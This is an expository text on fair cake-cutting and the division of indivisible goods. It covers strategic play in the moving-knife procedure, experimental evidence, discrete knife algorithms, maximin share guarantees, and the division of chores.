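An agent who calls at the recommended threshold is sure of a fair share, but she may get more if she knows the others' values and calls later. Brânzei and Miltersen give an example with two agents. Ann values the whole cake evenly, while Bob evenly values only the last quarter. If both are honest, Ann calls when the knife reaches the middle. Her share is worth 1/2 to her, and Bob's is worth 1 to him because it contains the whole quarter he values. If Ann waits until the knife reaches 3/4, her share is worth 3/4 to her and Bob's is still worth 1 to him.

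Calling honestly is therefore not always the best reply to an honest opponent. The honest outcome is also wasteful, because Bob's share includes a quarter of the cake that only Ann wants. Ann removes this waste if she waits until 3/4 for her own benefit, but she has no reason to stop there. An honest Bob calls at 7/8, where the part behind the knife is worth half to him, so Ann can wait until just before that. Everything she gains beyond 3/4 comes at his expense.

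The possible gain grows with the number of agents. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* proves that lying can raise an agent's share by almost 1 − 1/n, the most that any proportional procedure can allow. If everyone else wants only a thin slice at the right end, an honest agent gets 1/n of the cake, while one who waits gets nearly all of it.

If Ann doesn't know Bob's values, waiting is risky. If she holds out for 3/4 and Bob calls just before she does, she gets little more than 1/4. With two agents, holding out for a share t risks ending up with about 1 − t. Walsh, like many other researchers, assumes that agents are risk-averse in the strict sense that they never risk falling below the share they can guarantee, however large the possible gain. Under this assumption, Ann calls at the middle. The assumption seems too strong if Ann is almost certain that Bob wants only the far end of the field.

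### The threshold game

Brânzei and Miltersen study the case where all the agents are strategic and know one another's values. In their game, each agent chooses a threshold in advance for each of the n rounds, and calls when the piece behind the knife reaches her threshold for that round. A fixed order of the agents settles ties. The strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a better piece by changing her thresholds while the others keep theirs.

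Now suppose Bob has half of his value spread evenly over the first three quarters of the cake and the other half over the last quarter, so that his density is positive everywhere, as the theorems assume. His halfway point is at 3/4 and Ann's is at 1/2. Suppose both plan to call at 0.7, and Ann wins ties. She gets 0.7, and Bob gets the rest, which is worth about 0.53 to him. If Ann waited longer, Bob would take the left piece and leave her with 0.3. If Bob called earlier, he would get a piece worth less than 0.47 to him. Neither can gain by changing plans, so this is an equilibrium.

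The same reasoning works for any cut from 1/2 to 3/4. At one extreme Ann gets 1/2 and Bob gets 2/3, and at the other Ann gets 3/4 and Bob gets 1/2. The theory does not predict which cut in this range will occur.

These outcomes are all envy-free, and Brânzei and Miltersen prove that every pure equilibrium is envy-free for any number of agents. In each round but the last, some rival must call at the same moment as the winner. Otherwise the winner could raise her threshold slightly and take more cake.

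These rivals keep the cuts in place when one agent changes her plan. Suppose Ann stays silent in the round she was going to win. Her rival takes the same piece. In the round this rival would have won, the next agent in that tie takes the piece, and so on. Ann can therefore wait for any later piece, and she could also have called in any earlier round. If she envied somebody, she could call just before the knife reached the end of that person's piece and take nearly all of it. She would then be better off, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

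Conversely, any envy-free division into connected pieces is the outcome of some equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent sets her threshold for round k equal to her value for the k-th piece from the left. All remaining agents then call at every cut, and the tie rule gives each piece to its intended owner. An agent who deviates can get at most one of the other pieces, which she does not prefer to her own.

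Stromquist's sword, for example, divided the six-segment cake at about 2.18 and 4.36. To reproduce this division, all three agents call at 2.18 in the first round and A wins the tie. B and C then both call at 4.36 and C wins the tie. A gets 4.36 points instead of the 4 it would get by playing honestly.

Agents gain by waiting in this game because those who don't win a round can still get a later piece. If the game had only one round and the losers got nothing, the agents would undercut one another. Brânzei and Miltersen prove that, with positive densities, nobody gets any cake in the only pure equilibria of that one-round game.

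### Ties, threats and other premises

The tie rule has to suit the agents' values. Suppose Bob wins ties instead of Ann. In equilibrium both must still call at the same point, and Bob now gets the left piece. He accepts it only if the cut is at 3/4 or later, while Ann accepts the right piece only if the cut is at 1/2 or earlier. No cut satisfies both, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Brânzei and Miltersen use a similar example, with halfway points at 0.5 and 0.92, and call the dependence on ties an "annoying (but unavoidable) flaw". The flaw matters because a referee who knew enough to choose the right tie-breaking order would already know much of what the knife is supposed to reveal.

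This difficulty does not arise when agents have identical values, because an equilibrium then exists under every fixed order. Other agents can reach an approximate equilibrium. If Ann calls at 0.699 and Bob at 0.7, they do not tie, and Ann could gain only 0.001 by waiting. With more agents, the intended winner of each round calls slightly before the others, and the gaps must be small enough that a shift in an early cut does not disrupt later rounds. For any ε > 0, Brânzei and Miltersen construct thresholds from which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. The resulting division has envy of at most ε, and the construction works under any tie rule, even a random one.

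The assumption of positive densities also matters, because without it an equilibrium can involve envy. Suppose Ann values the left third of the cake at 0.4, the middle third at nothing and the right third at 0.6, while Bob and Carol value the whole cake evenly. Ann plans to call at the end of the left third. Bob and Carol plan to call at the middle of the cake if she doesn't, and in the second round both plan to call once the piece is a third of the cake. Ann gets the left third, Bob the middle and Carol the right, so Ann envies Carol. But if Ann lets the first piece go, the cuts move to 1/2 and 5/6, and each of the last two pieces is worth only 0.3 to her. Nobody can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. No rival plans to call when Ann does, but she has no reason to wait longer because the middle third is worth nothing to her.

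Brânzei and Miltersen assume that agents know each other's values. They defend this with the example of countries dividing land at the end of a war, where each usually knows which areas the others want. The assumption is plausible for some disputes, but equilibrium requires precise knowledge. To hold Ann to 0.7, Bob must call at exactly the same point as she does.

The restriction to thresholds seems harder to defend. An agent's plan can depend on the round number but not on who has left or where earlier cuts fell. Brânzei and Miltersen note that if thresholds can also depend on who has left, the game may have no envy-free equilibrium. They leave open what happens in the full game, where agents decide moment to moment as the knife moves.

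Thresholds also let agents rely on threats that they would not want to carry out. In the equilibrium at 0.7, Bob's plan to call there stops Ann from waiting. But if she stayed silent, calling would give him only 0.47. He could be sure of at least half by letting the knife run on to 3/4, so Ann has good reason to doubt that he would call at 0.7.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) avoids such threats by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because each agent's plan must be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches in practice. The paper studies generalised cut-and-choose protocols, in which agents make cuts and choose pieces one after another, and each next step depends on the choices made and the order of the cuts. The moving-knife procedure fits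 this description only in the version with marks.

In the example with positive densities, whoever marks first now gains, like a cutter in cut-and-choose who knows what the other person will choose. If Ann marks first, she marks at about 3/4, because if she marked further right, Bob would undercut her and take the left piece himself. If Bob marks first, he marks at about 1/2, and Ann undercuts him slightly, leaving him the right piece, which is worth about 2/3 to him.

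Brânzei and colleagues prove that every such protocol with a bounded number of steps has an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. They restrict the cuts to a fine grid and work backwards from the last move, choosing the best action at each point. An exact equilibrium exists if the protocol may break ties based on the full history of play. If the protocol is proportional, every exact equilibrium is too, because an agent who received less than 1/n of the cake's value, by her own valuation, could switch to the honest strategy and guarantee herself that share. In an approximate equilibrium, she may fall short of 1/n by at most ε.

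Envy-freeness is less robust to strategic play than proportionality. The three-agent method of Selfridge and Conway is envy-free under honest play, but Brânzei and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which one agent envies another. By deviating from honest play, she raises the value of her own share from at most 0.41 to 0.46, but she values another agent's share at 0.54. They also design a protocol whose Nash equilibria produce exactly the envy-free connected divisions, again for positive densities. They leave open whether any protocol can guarantee envy-free outcomes in subgame-perfect equilibrium. For the marked version of the moving knife, then, proportionality holds under strategic play with much weaker assumptions than the 2013 result on envy requires.

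### Obvious manipulations

Few agents can work out an equilibrium, so it also matters how easily they can see that a lie might benefit them. A procedure is strategy-proof if lying never benefits an agent, but this is too strict a requirement for a fair method. Brânzei and Miltersen proved in 2015 that a deterministic strategy-proof method based on cut and evaluation queries must give everything to one agent when there are two, and must leave at least one agent with nothing when there are three or more, as Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019) recall in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*.

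Ortega and Segal-Halevi use a weaker test, which Troyan and Morrill proposed for other kinds of allocation. A profitable lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. An agent can make these comparisons without knowing how likely each result is.

The original moving-knife procedure fails the test. When the knife reaches Ann's threshold, an honest call gives her a piece worth exactly that threshold. If she stays silent, she might get almost the whole cake. The best result of waiting is clearly better than the result of calling, and she can see this while the knife is moving.

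"Leftmost leaves" is the version with marks and updated thresholds, in which all agents mark at the same time. Honest agents receive the same shares as with the knife, but Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that this version has no obvious manipulation. When Ann makes her mark, she does not know where the others' marks are. If she is honest, at best everyone else leaves with a sliver and she gets nearly all the remaining cake, and at worst, with k agents present, she gets a k-th of it. Lying cannot improve either her best or her worst result.

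It matters here whether thresholds are fixed or updated as agents leave. Suppose one of five agents leaves with the first tenth of a cake that Ann values evenly. Under a fixed threshold, Ann would honestly ask for 0.2 of the cake, even though four agents now share 0.9. If she instead asks for an equal share of what remains in each round (a quarter now, then a third, then half), she is sure of at least 0.225. This lie is an obvious manipulation because it improves her worst result.

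Agents can still gain by lying under a procedure that passes the test. In the opening example, Ann gains just as much by marking 3/4 on paper as by waiting for the knife to get there. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) shows that the updated version fails a different test, under which any lie that might benefit the liar must also risk leaving them with less than 1/n. In the six-segment example, C values the remaining cake at 10 points after A leaves, and a fair share of the whole is 4. This surplus lets C hold out for 6 points instead of 5 without risking that fair share. C gets the 6 points because an honest B would call later.

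### What people do in the laboratory

*Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* reports a second experiment, in which 114 people divided cakes with one another instead of with computer players. In both experiments, people divided each cake seven times. They did not know the others' values in the first five rounds but saw them on the screen in the last two. The instructions recommended the honest cuts but added that other cuts might earn more or fewer points. The whole cake was worth 120 points to everyone, and people's points determined their pay.

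People departed from the recommended first cut or choice at least 40% of the time under every procedure, and up to 85% of the time under some. They did so even in the first round, when they knew nothing about the other participants. Their average earnings with the marked version of the moving knife were as follows.

| Opponents | Agents | Honest first mark | Other first mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer players | 3 | 40 points | 52 points |
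| Computer players | 4 | 30 points | 19 points |
| People | 2 | 84 points | 82 points |
| People | 3 | 75 points | 77 points |

Both differences are statistically significant against computer players, but neither is against people. In the three-agent cake with computer players, a subject who marked just before the next player's mark would have earned 80 points, twice the honest amount. Manipulators therefore captured, on average, less than a third of the 40 points they could have gained. With four agents, they lost more than a third of what honesty would have earned them.

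Seeing the others' values did not clearly help with the moving knife either. Average earnings rose from 75 to 81 points in the three-agent games between people, but fell from 48 to 45 in the three-agent games with computer players, and neither change was significant at the 5% level. Over the seven rounds, people became less honest in both experiments.

Even in cut-and-choose, fewer than a third of cutters avoided moves that their opponent's earlier choices had already shown to be inferior. The equilibria of the threshold game require every agent to find an exact best reply, so it is doubtful that the game predicts behaviour.

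The evidence on obvious manipulations is more encouraging but indirect. Ortega and Segal-Halevi report that, in the experiment with computer players, people were honest in 44% of plays of procedures that pass their test and 31% of plays of those that fail. With two opponents, honesty was 29 percentage points more common in leftmost leaves than in the last diminisher. However, the experiment used different cakes for different procedures, and people were also often honest in the Selfridge–Conway method, which fails the test. The experiments also all used marks rather than a moving knife, so they didn't test the temptation to keep quiet as the knife passes one's threshold, which separates the original procedure from leftmost leaves.

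### When agents arrive one at a time

When people share a cake at an office party, some may have to leave before others arrive. In Walsh's online version of the moving knife, the first few agents to arrive play one round. The winner leaves, the next agent arrives, and another round begins with the remaining cake. The referee knows from the start how many agents will come.

No online procedure can guarantee everyone a proportional share, because the last agent may value only cake that others have already taken. Walsh's version guarantees each agent a fair share only of what remains when she arrives.

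An agent may gain by arriving late. Suppose two agents play each round. Ann values the cake evenly, Bob values the middle and right thirds equally and the left third at zero, and Carol values the leftmost sixth at 1/3 and the right third at 2/3. If they arrive in that order, Ann takes the left third, Bob the middle third and Carol the right third, worth 2/3 to her. If Carol arrives before Bob, she calls when the knife has passed 1/6 of the cake and leaves with a piece worth only 1/3 to her.

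Two agents who are both present can also wait by agreement. Suppose four agents are to share a cake and only the first two have arrived. They secretly agree not to call until both value the piece behind the knife at 3/4 or more. One of them takes it, and they later divide it between themselves with another moving knife, so each gets at least 3/8 instead of 1/4. By waiting even longer, they can each get almost half. The other two agents can't prevent this because they haven't arrived, whereas in the ordinary procedure they would be present and could call at a quarter.

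Walsh prefers an online version of cut-and-choose. The first agent cuts a slice before the second arrives. The second then either takes the slice and leaves or lets the cutter take it and leave, and the agent who remains cuts the next slice. Because the two cannot make an agreement before the cut, a risk-averse cutter cuts honestly, and a risk-averse newcomer has no reason to risk refusing a good slice.

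Walsh also simulated both methods with 2 to 64 honest agents, using 10,000 random cakes for each group size. Compared with offline versions, in which everyone is present from the start, online cut-and-choose lost much less value than the online moving knife. With eight agents, the average share under online cut-and-choose was within about 20% of the offline average. In large groups, the worst-off agent did badly under both methods, because someone who arrived late was likely to find little cake she wanted.

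## Goods that cannot be cut

When goods are indivisible, the knife can stop only between one good and the next, rather than at any point as in a cake. An agent's value for the goods it has passed therefore rises in jumps, as David's did when the house was added to the pile, and larger jumps weaken what the procedure can guarantee.

### One good at a time

Suksompong's *Fairly Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Items* (2017) describes a discrete moving knife for goods in a line, such as offices on a corridor, shops on a street or days at a conference centre.

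1. The referee starts with an empty bundle at the left end of the line.
2. He adds goods one at a time until some agent values the bundle at her threshold or more.
3. That agent takes the bundle and leaves. If several agents qualify, the referee picks one of them.
4. The others continue with a new bundle, starting from the next good.
5. When everyone has a bundle, the referee hands out any leftover goods as he likes.

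If the leftovers go to the last agent, everyone gets a block of neighbouring goods. The threshold depends on two numbers, the agent's value V for all the goods together and her value d for the good she likes best. For additive valuations, Suksompong uses

t = V/n − d(n − 1)/n.

Suppose three research groups, A, B and C, share nine offices on a corridor. Each group distributes 18 points among them.

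| Office | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Value to C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A's threshold is 6 − 4/3 = 4⅔ points. B and C, whose best offices are worth 3, each have a threshold of 4. The first two offices are worth only 4 points to A, so the referee adds a third, and A takes offices 1 to 3, worth 6. C then takes offices 4 and 5, also worth 6. B reaches its threshold with offices 6 and 7 and also takes the two leftover offices, for a total of 12 points.

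### What each agent is sure of

To see where the threshold comes from, follow an agent who is still waiting when someone else takes a bundle. Before its last good joined, she valued that bundle at less than t, or she would have qualified for it herself. The last good added at most d, so she has lost less than t + d. At worst, all n − 1 others leave before her, and what remains must still be worth t to her:

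V − (n − 1)(t + d) = t.

Solving for t gives Suksompong's threshold. If fewer than n − 1 agents have left, an agent still waiting has lost less value, so the remaining goods are worth at least t to her and the referee cannot run out of goods before she qualifies. Every honest agent therefore gets a bundle worth at least V/n − d(n − 1)/n to her, whatever the others do. As with a cake, an agent who expects no competition can gain by keeping quiet, but she then loses this guarantee.

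When there are many small goods, d is tiny compared with V/n, so the guarantee is close to a proportional share. David valued the goods at £299,200 in total and the house alone at £230,000, so the formula gives a negative number for him, and the guarantee holds even if he receives nothing.

No other rule can guarantee more in terms of V, d and n. Take qn + n − 1 identical goods worth d each, where q is any whole number. If every agent received at least q + 1 goods, they would need qn + n goods, one more than there are. Somebody therefore gets at most q goods, worth qd, and the formula gives exactly that:

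(qn + n − 1)d/n − d(n − 1)/n = qd.

If four agents share 11 identical goods, an equal share is 2¾ goods, but at least one agent must get two or fewer. Suksompong's example is the case q = 0, in which n agents want n − 1 goods and at least one gets nothing.

This argument holds even if the rule can hand out goods in any combination, so requiring blocks does not weaken the worst-case guarantee. In particular cases, though, it can rule out a fair division. Suppose two agents both value three goods in a line at 1, 2 and 1. Giving one agent the middle good and the other the two ends is fair, since each gets 2, but any division into blocks leaves someone with at most 1. Determining whether a proportional division into blocks exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large input, whereas the discrete knife needs about mn steps for m goods and n agents.

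The referee also has to give the left-hand block to whoever's threshold it meets first, rather than choose that person in advance. Suppose Ann values only the last three of 100 goods, at 1 each, and Bob values all 100 at 1 each. Ann's threshold is 1 and Bob's is 49½. If Ann must have the left-hand block, it has to extend to good 98 to meet her threshold, which leaves Bob with only two goods.

### Proportionality up to one good

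Since proportional divisions of indivisible goods may not exist, researchers often settle for a weaker condition, which Conitzer, Freeman and Shah introduced in 2017. A division is proportional up to one good, or PROP1, if each agent either has a proportional share or would reach one by adding a single good g from outside her bundle:

Vᵢ(Xᵢ ∪ {g}) ≥ V/n.

Neither PROP1 nor the discrete knife's guarantee implies the other, although their bounds are similar. An agent falls short of V/n by at most d in a PROP1 division and by at most d(n − 1)/n under the discrete knife.

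Suppose two agents both value the first good in a line at 40 and each of the next 60 goods at 1. Their threshold is 50 − 20 = 30. If one agent takes the first good and the other gets the remaining 60, the first agent has 40, which is above the threshold. But adding any other good would bring her only to 41, short of her fair share of 50, so the division is not PROP1. Conversely, if two agents share two identical goods, giving both to one agent is PROP1, because adding one good would give the other her fair share, whereas the discrete knife would give each agent one good.

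*Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores* (2018) shows that a different way of using the knife does produce PROP1 divisions into blocks. The referee treats each good as a stretch of cake and runs the ordinary moving-knife procedure, which may cut through some goods. If all the items are goods, he can then give each cut good to the leftmost agent who holds part of it. An agent loses at most part of one good, at the left end of her piece, and adding that good to her bundle would bring her back to at least V/n. In the example with 61 goods, the knife stops at 50, so each agent gets exactly half.

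PROP1 also follows from a limit on envy. A division is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if any envy that agent i feels towards agent j would disappear once someone removed a single good from j's bundle. Hoefer and Varricchio, in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, prove the implication for additive valuations by adding up agent i's comparisons with everyone else. Let g\* be her value for the best good outside her bundle. Each other bundle is worth at most Vᵢ(Xᵢ) + g\* to her, so V is at most n·Vᵢ(Xᵢ) + (n − 1)g\*, and therefore

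Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ V/n − g\*(n − 1)/n.

Adding the good g\* to her bundle raises its value above V/n, so the division is PROP1. Since g\* is worth at most d to her, every EF1 division also meets the discrete knife's guarantee. A PROP1 division need not be EF1. For example, giving both of two identical goods to one agent satisfies PROP1 but not EF1.

In *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Andersen, Caragiannis and colleagues (2025) prove that EF1 implies PROP1 for submodular valuations as well as additive ones. Under a submodular valuation, a good adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one inside it. They give a counterexample for XOS valuations, each of which is the maximum of several additive ones. Three agents share seven goods and value any bundle at the number of goods in it, except that a single good is already worth 2. They receive one, three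 and three goods. Removing a good from either larger bundle leaves two goods, which the agent with one good values at 2, the same as her own, so the division is EF1. But adding a second good to her bundle would still leave it worth 2, less than her proportional share of 7/3, so the division is not PROP1.

When valuations are additive, agents can easily achieve EF1, and with it the knife's guarantee, by taking turns picking their favourite remaining good. The discrete knife therefore seems unattractive unless the agents need blocks of neighbouring goods or would rather judge one growing bundle than rank all the goods.

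### Envy and the leftovers

With the discrete knife, an agent does not envy anyone who left before her if the last good added to that person's bundle is removed. She valued the bundle at less than t before that good was added, and she values her own at t or more. The one-way rule for cakes therefore holds here up to the removal of one good.

An agent can find later bundles, or the leftovers, far better than her own. Suppose two agents share 100 identical goods worth 1 each. If both use a threshold of 25, the first leaves with 25 goods and the second reaches her threshold at good 50. If the second also takes the 50 leftover goods, she has 75. With Suksompong's threshold of 49½, each agent gets 50. The lower threshold, 1/(2n) of the total, is a cautious choice that makes sense for subadditive valuations, as the next section explains, but with additive valuations it only creates envy.

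Choosing the best threshold does not remove envy when agents have different tastes. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share 30 goods. Bob and Carol value each good at 1. Ann values the first nine goods at 1 each, the next 11 at nothing and the last ten at 2 each. Her threshold is 8⅓ and theirs is 9⅓, so Ann gets the first nine goods, Bob the next ten and Carol the last 11. Ann values Carol's bundle at 20 and her own at 9. Carol's bundle would still be worth at least 18 to Ann after removing any one good, so the division is far from EF1.

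Envy this large is avoidable even when the goods are divided into blocks. Suksompong proves that, for any number of agents, some division into blocks limits each agent's envy to twice the highest value that anyone places on a single good. For two agents, the limit is half that. In the example with Ann, the limit is 4, and her envy is 11.

### One large good

Suppose three agents agree that one good is worth 50 and that fifty other goods are worth 1 each. The total is 100, but d is so large that the discrete knife's guarantee is 100/3 − 100/3 = 0. A much better division, which is easy to find, gives one agent the large good and the other two 25 small goods each.

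Raising the thresholds to 25 is not enough to produce this division. If the large good is 25th in the line, adding it raises the bundle's value from 24 to 74. The first agent takes that bundle, the second takes the next 25 goods, and the third gets the one that remains.

Since V/n is out of reach for two of the three agents, it is also the wrong standard to hold the procedure to. A more suitable one is the maximin share, which Eric Budish introduced. An agent imagines dividing the goods into n bundles herself and then receiving the one she values least. Her maximin share is the most that she can secure in this way:

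μᵢ = max over divisions (P₁, …, Pₙ) of the smallest Vᵢ(Pⱼ).

In this example, the maximin share is 25 for everyone. In David's family it is zero, because dividing three goods into four bundles leaves at least one bundle empty. For additive valuations, the maximin share never exceeds V/n, because the n bundles are worth V in total and the least valuable one cannot be worth more than the average.

A division that gives every agent her full maximin share is also PROP1, which can be proved with the discrete knife. Suppose an agent has a bundle worth a, and no single extra good would bring her up to V/n. Every outside good is then worth less than V/n − a. She could add one of them to her bundle and sweep the other goods into new bundles, closing each as soon as it is worth more than a. Every bundle except the last would be worth more than a but less than V/n, which leaves more than V/n for the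 last. All n bundles would be worth more than a, so her maximin share is also more than a, and her original bundle falls short of it. A PROP1 division does not always give agents their maximin shares. If two agents divide two identical goods, giving both to one agent satisfies PROP1, but the other gets nothing although her maximin share is one good.

### Half the maximin share for everyone

The remedy for large goods is to hand them out individually and use the knife only for the rest. Scaling each agent's values so that her maximin share is 1 simplifies the numbers. An agent whose maximin share is zero needs no goods to reach it and can be left out. The version in the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), which shares its title with Hoefer and Varricchio's notes, works essentially as follows.

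1. If some agent values a single good at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves. Repeat this until no remaining agent values any remaining good so highly.
2. The other agents share the other goods by the discrete moving knife, all with a threshold of 1/2. The last agent takes everything that remains.

An agent who leaves with a single good has at least half her maximin share, and her departure does not lower the maximin share of anyone who remains. Each remaining agent can divide the original goods into n bundles that she values at 1 or more. If she removes the good that was taken and spreads the rest of its bundle over the other bundles, she has n − 1 bundles worth at least 1 each, so her maximin share among n − 1 agents is still at least 1. The same argument applies to every later departure, so when k agents are left for the second step, each values the remaining goods at k or more.

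During the sweep, every good is worth less than 1/2 to every agent still present. When someone else takes a bundle, a waiting agent valued it at less than 1/2 before the last good was added, so the whole bundle is worth less than 1 to her. After j agents have left, the remaining goods are therefore worth more than k − j to her, which is at least 1, so she is sure to reach 1/2. The last agent gets her whole maximin share.

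In the example with one large good, the first agent takes it, and the other two use a threshold of 12½. The second agent gets 13 small goods and the last gets 37. The guarantee holds, but a higher threshold would have been fairer. Suksompong's formula, applied to the two remaining agents and the 50 small goods, gives a threshold of 24½, and each agent gets 25 goods.

The fraction 1/2 is a compromise between the two steps. If agents took single goods only when they were worth at least τ, the goods left for the sweep would each be worth less than τ, and the sweep could use a threshold of 1 − τ. The guarantee is the smaller of τ and 1 − τ, which is largest when τ is 1/2. If there are no large goods to begin with, the sweep alone does better, an observation that *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (2019) credits to Ghodsi and colleagues. For example, when no good is worth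 more than a tenth of anyone's maximin share, everyone can get nine tenths of their share.

Computing a maximin share is NP-hard, but a small change to the procedure avoids the computation. Each agent can divide her value for the remaining goods by the number of agents still present, and use half of this average instead of half her maximin share. The average is at least as large as her maximin share, so she gets no less than before. She recalculates the average whenever someone leaves during the first step, and keeps it fixed during the second.

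The drawback of the remedy is that bundles may no longer be contiguous blocks. If a large good in the middle of the line goes to one agent, another agent's bundle may contain goods on both sides of it.

### Beyond one half

Researchers call the second step bag filling, and the survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) presents it as an extension of the moving knife. Most algorithms that improve on 1/2 for additive valuations keep the same two steps but also allocate small sets of goods before filling bags.

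The first step is to reduce the problem to the case in which all agents rank the goods in the same order. The referee sorts each agent's values from highest to lowest and treats the highest as her value for an imaginary good 1, the second-highest as her value for imaginary good 2, and so on. After dividing the imaginary goods, he goes through them in order, and the owner of each one picks her favourite remaining real good. When the owner of imaginary good 5 picks, only four real goods have been taken, so she can get one she values at least as much as imaginary good 5.

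When k agents are present and all rank the goods in the same order, an agent who is satisfied with goods k and k + 1 can take both without harming the others. Suppose another agent divides the goods into k bundles, each worth at least her maximin share. Two of the top k + 1 goods must share a bundle, and she can swap those two for goods k and k + 1 without lowering the value of any other bundle. Once that pair is gone, she still has k − 1 bundles that are each worth at least her maximin share. If no agent is satisfied with the pair, good k + 1 and the goods after it must each be worth less than half of every agent's target, which makes the later sweep easier.

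Such rules raised the guarantee from 2/3 to 3/4 and then slightly higher, and Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) raised it to 10/13 in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. The best fraction that holds for any number of agents is now 7/9, which Huang and Zhou (2025) proved in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*. When k agents remain, they start a bag with goods 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1, so that the most valuable goods go in first and cannot cause a large jump at the end. They also avoid computing maximin shares. Each agent's target starts at V/n, and if a run of the algorithm leaves her without a bundle, her target was too high and the next run lowers it. Huang and Zhou checked their main results with the proof assistant Lean.

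No procedure can guarantee full maximin shares for every number of agents. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (2026) gives an example with four agents and eleven goods in which any division leaves somebody with at most 20/21 of her maximin share. With four agents and ten goods or fewer, everyone can always get her full share.

The best possible fraction approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, and Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, proved this independently in November 2026. The convergence may be very slow. Lin and colleagues bound the shortfall by a constant times (log log n / log n)^(1/8), and the second factor is still about 0.8 for a billion agents. Their bound therefore does not improve on 7/9 for groups of realistic size.

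For subadditive valuations, the proof of the half share fails at its first counting step. Suppose n agents share n identical keys, and each agent needs only one. To each agent, any single key is worth 1, and so is the whole set. Her maximin share is 1, but the goods are together worth 1 instead of n, so she cannot conclude from the value of what others have taken that enough remains for her.

Other methods guarantee less for subadditive valuations than for additive ones. *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) proves that up to four agents can each be guaranteed half their maximin share, and no method can guarantee more, even for two. For larger groups of n agents, *Beating the Logarithmic Barrier for the Subadditive Maximin Share Problem* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2025) proves a fraction on the order of 1/(log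 log n)². *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026) replaces this with more than 1/(8(1 + log\* n)), where log\* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less.

| Valuations | Number of agents | Guaranteed fraction of the maximin share | Highest fraction not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 |
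| Additive | 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 |
| Additive | any | 7/9 | 20/21 |
| Additive | growing without limit | approaches 1 | 1 − c/(log n)², for some constant c > 0 |
| XOS | any | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | up to 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | any | more than 1/(8(1 + log\* n)) | 1/2 |

No one yet knows whether some constant fraction works for all subadditive valuations, but the answer matters little in practice because Li and Sun's exact formula gives 1/14 for groups of five to 16 agents and 1/30 for every larger group that could exist. It would be more useful to know whether these fractions can be brought closer to 1/2.

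### Chores and unequal burdens

The knife can also divide chores, tasks that each agent would rather avoid. Valuations then measure burden, and an agent's maximin share is the smallest burden she can guarantee herself if she divides the chores into n bundles and receives the most burdensome one. When agents are equally responsible for the chores, a division always exists in which nobody's burden exceeds 13/11 of her maximin share.

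Colleagues with different working hours should not do equal amounts. Let wᵢ be the part of the burden that agent i ought to carry, with all these entitlements adding up to 1. Her weighted maximin share is

WMMSᵢ = wᵢ × min over divisions (A₁, …, Aₙ) of the largest Vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ.

To calculate her weighted share, an agent divides the chores into one bundle for each agent, keeping the largest ratio of cost to entitlement as low as possible, and multiplies this ratio by her own entitlement. If the entitlements are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and there are ten chores of cost 1, the bundles contain five, three and two chores, so the weighted shares are 5, 3 and 2. If there is only one chore, of cost 1, it goes in the bundle for the agent with the largest entitlement. The ratio is then 2, and the weighted shares are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. If the agent with the smallest entitlement received the chore, her cost would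 be two and a half times her share.

An ordinary sweep cannot prevent such mistakes, because a bundle that is reasonable for one agent may be too much for another. Seddighin and Seddighin (2025), in *Improved Weighted Maximin Share Guarantees for Indivisible Chores*, therefore add agents in layers, starting with those with the largest entitlements. They assume, as with goods, that all agents rank the chores in the same order.

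1. The referee lines up the chores from costliest to cheapest. At first, only the agent with the largest entitlement takes part.
2. Let w be the smallest entitlement in the current layer. Each agent i in the layer gets 3wᵢ/w tickets, rounded down.
3. The knife moves along the line for as long as the enlarged bundle would cost at least one ticket holder no more than (18/5)w. When it stops, a ticket holder for whom the bundle is within this limit takes it and gives up one ticket.
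4. When the tickets run out, the agents in the layer retire. Those with the next-largest entitlements form a new layer, just large enough for its combined entitlement to be at least 4/5 of that of everyone who has retired. If too few agents remain for this, they all join.

With goods, an agent takes a bundle as soon as it is big enough. Here she takes it just before it becomes too big for everyone. She takes at most 3wᵢ/w bundles, each costing her at most (18/5)w, so her total cost is at most

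(3wᵢ/w) × (18/5)w = (54/5)wᵢ.

If each agent's costs are scaled so that her weighted maximin share equals wᵢ, this is 54/5, or 10.8, times her share.

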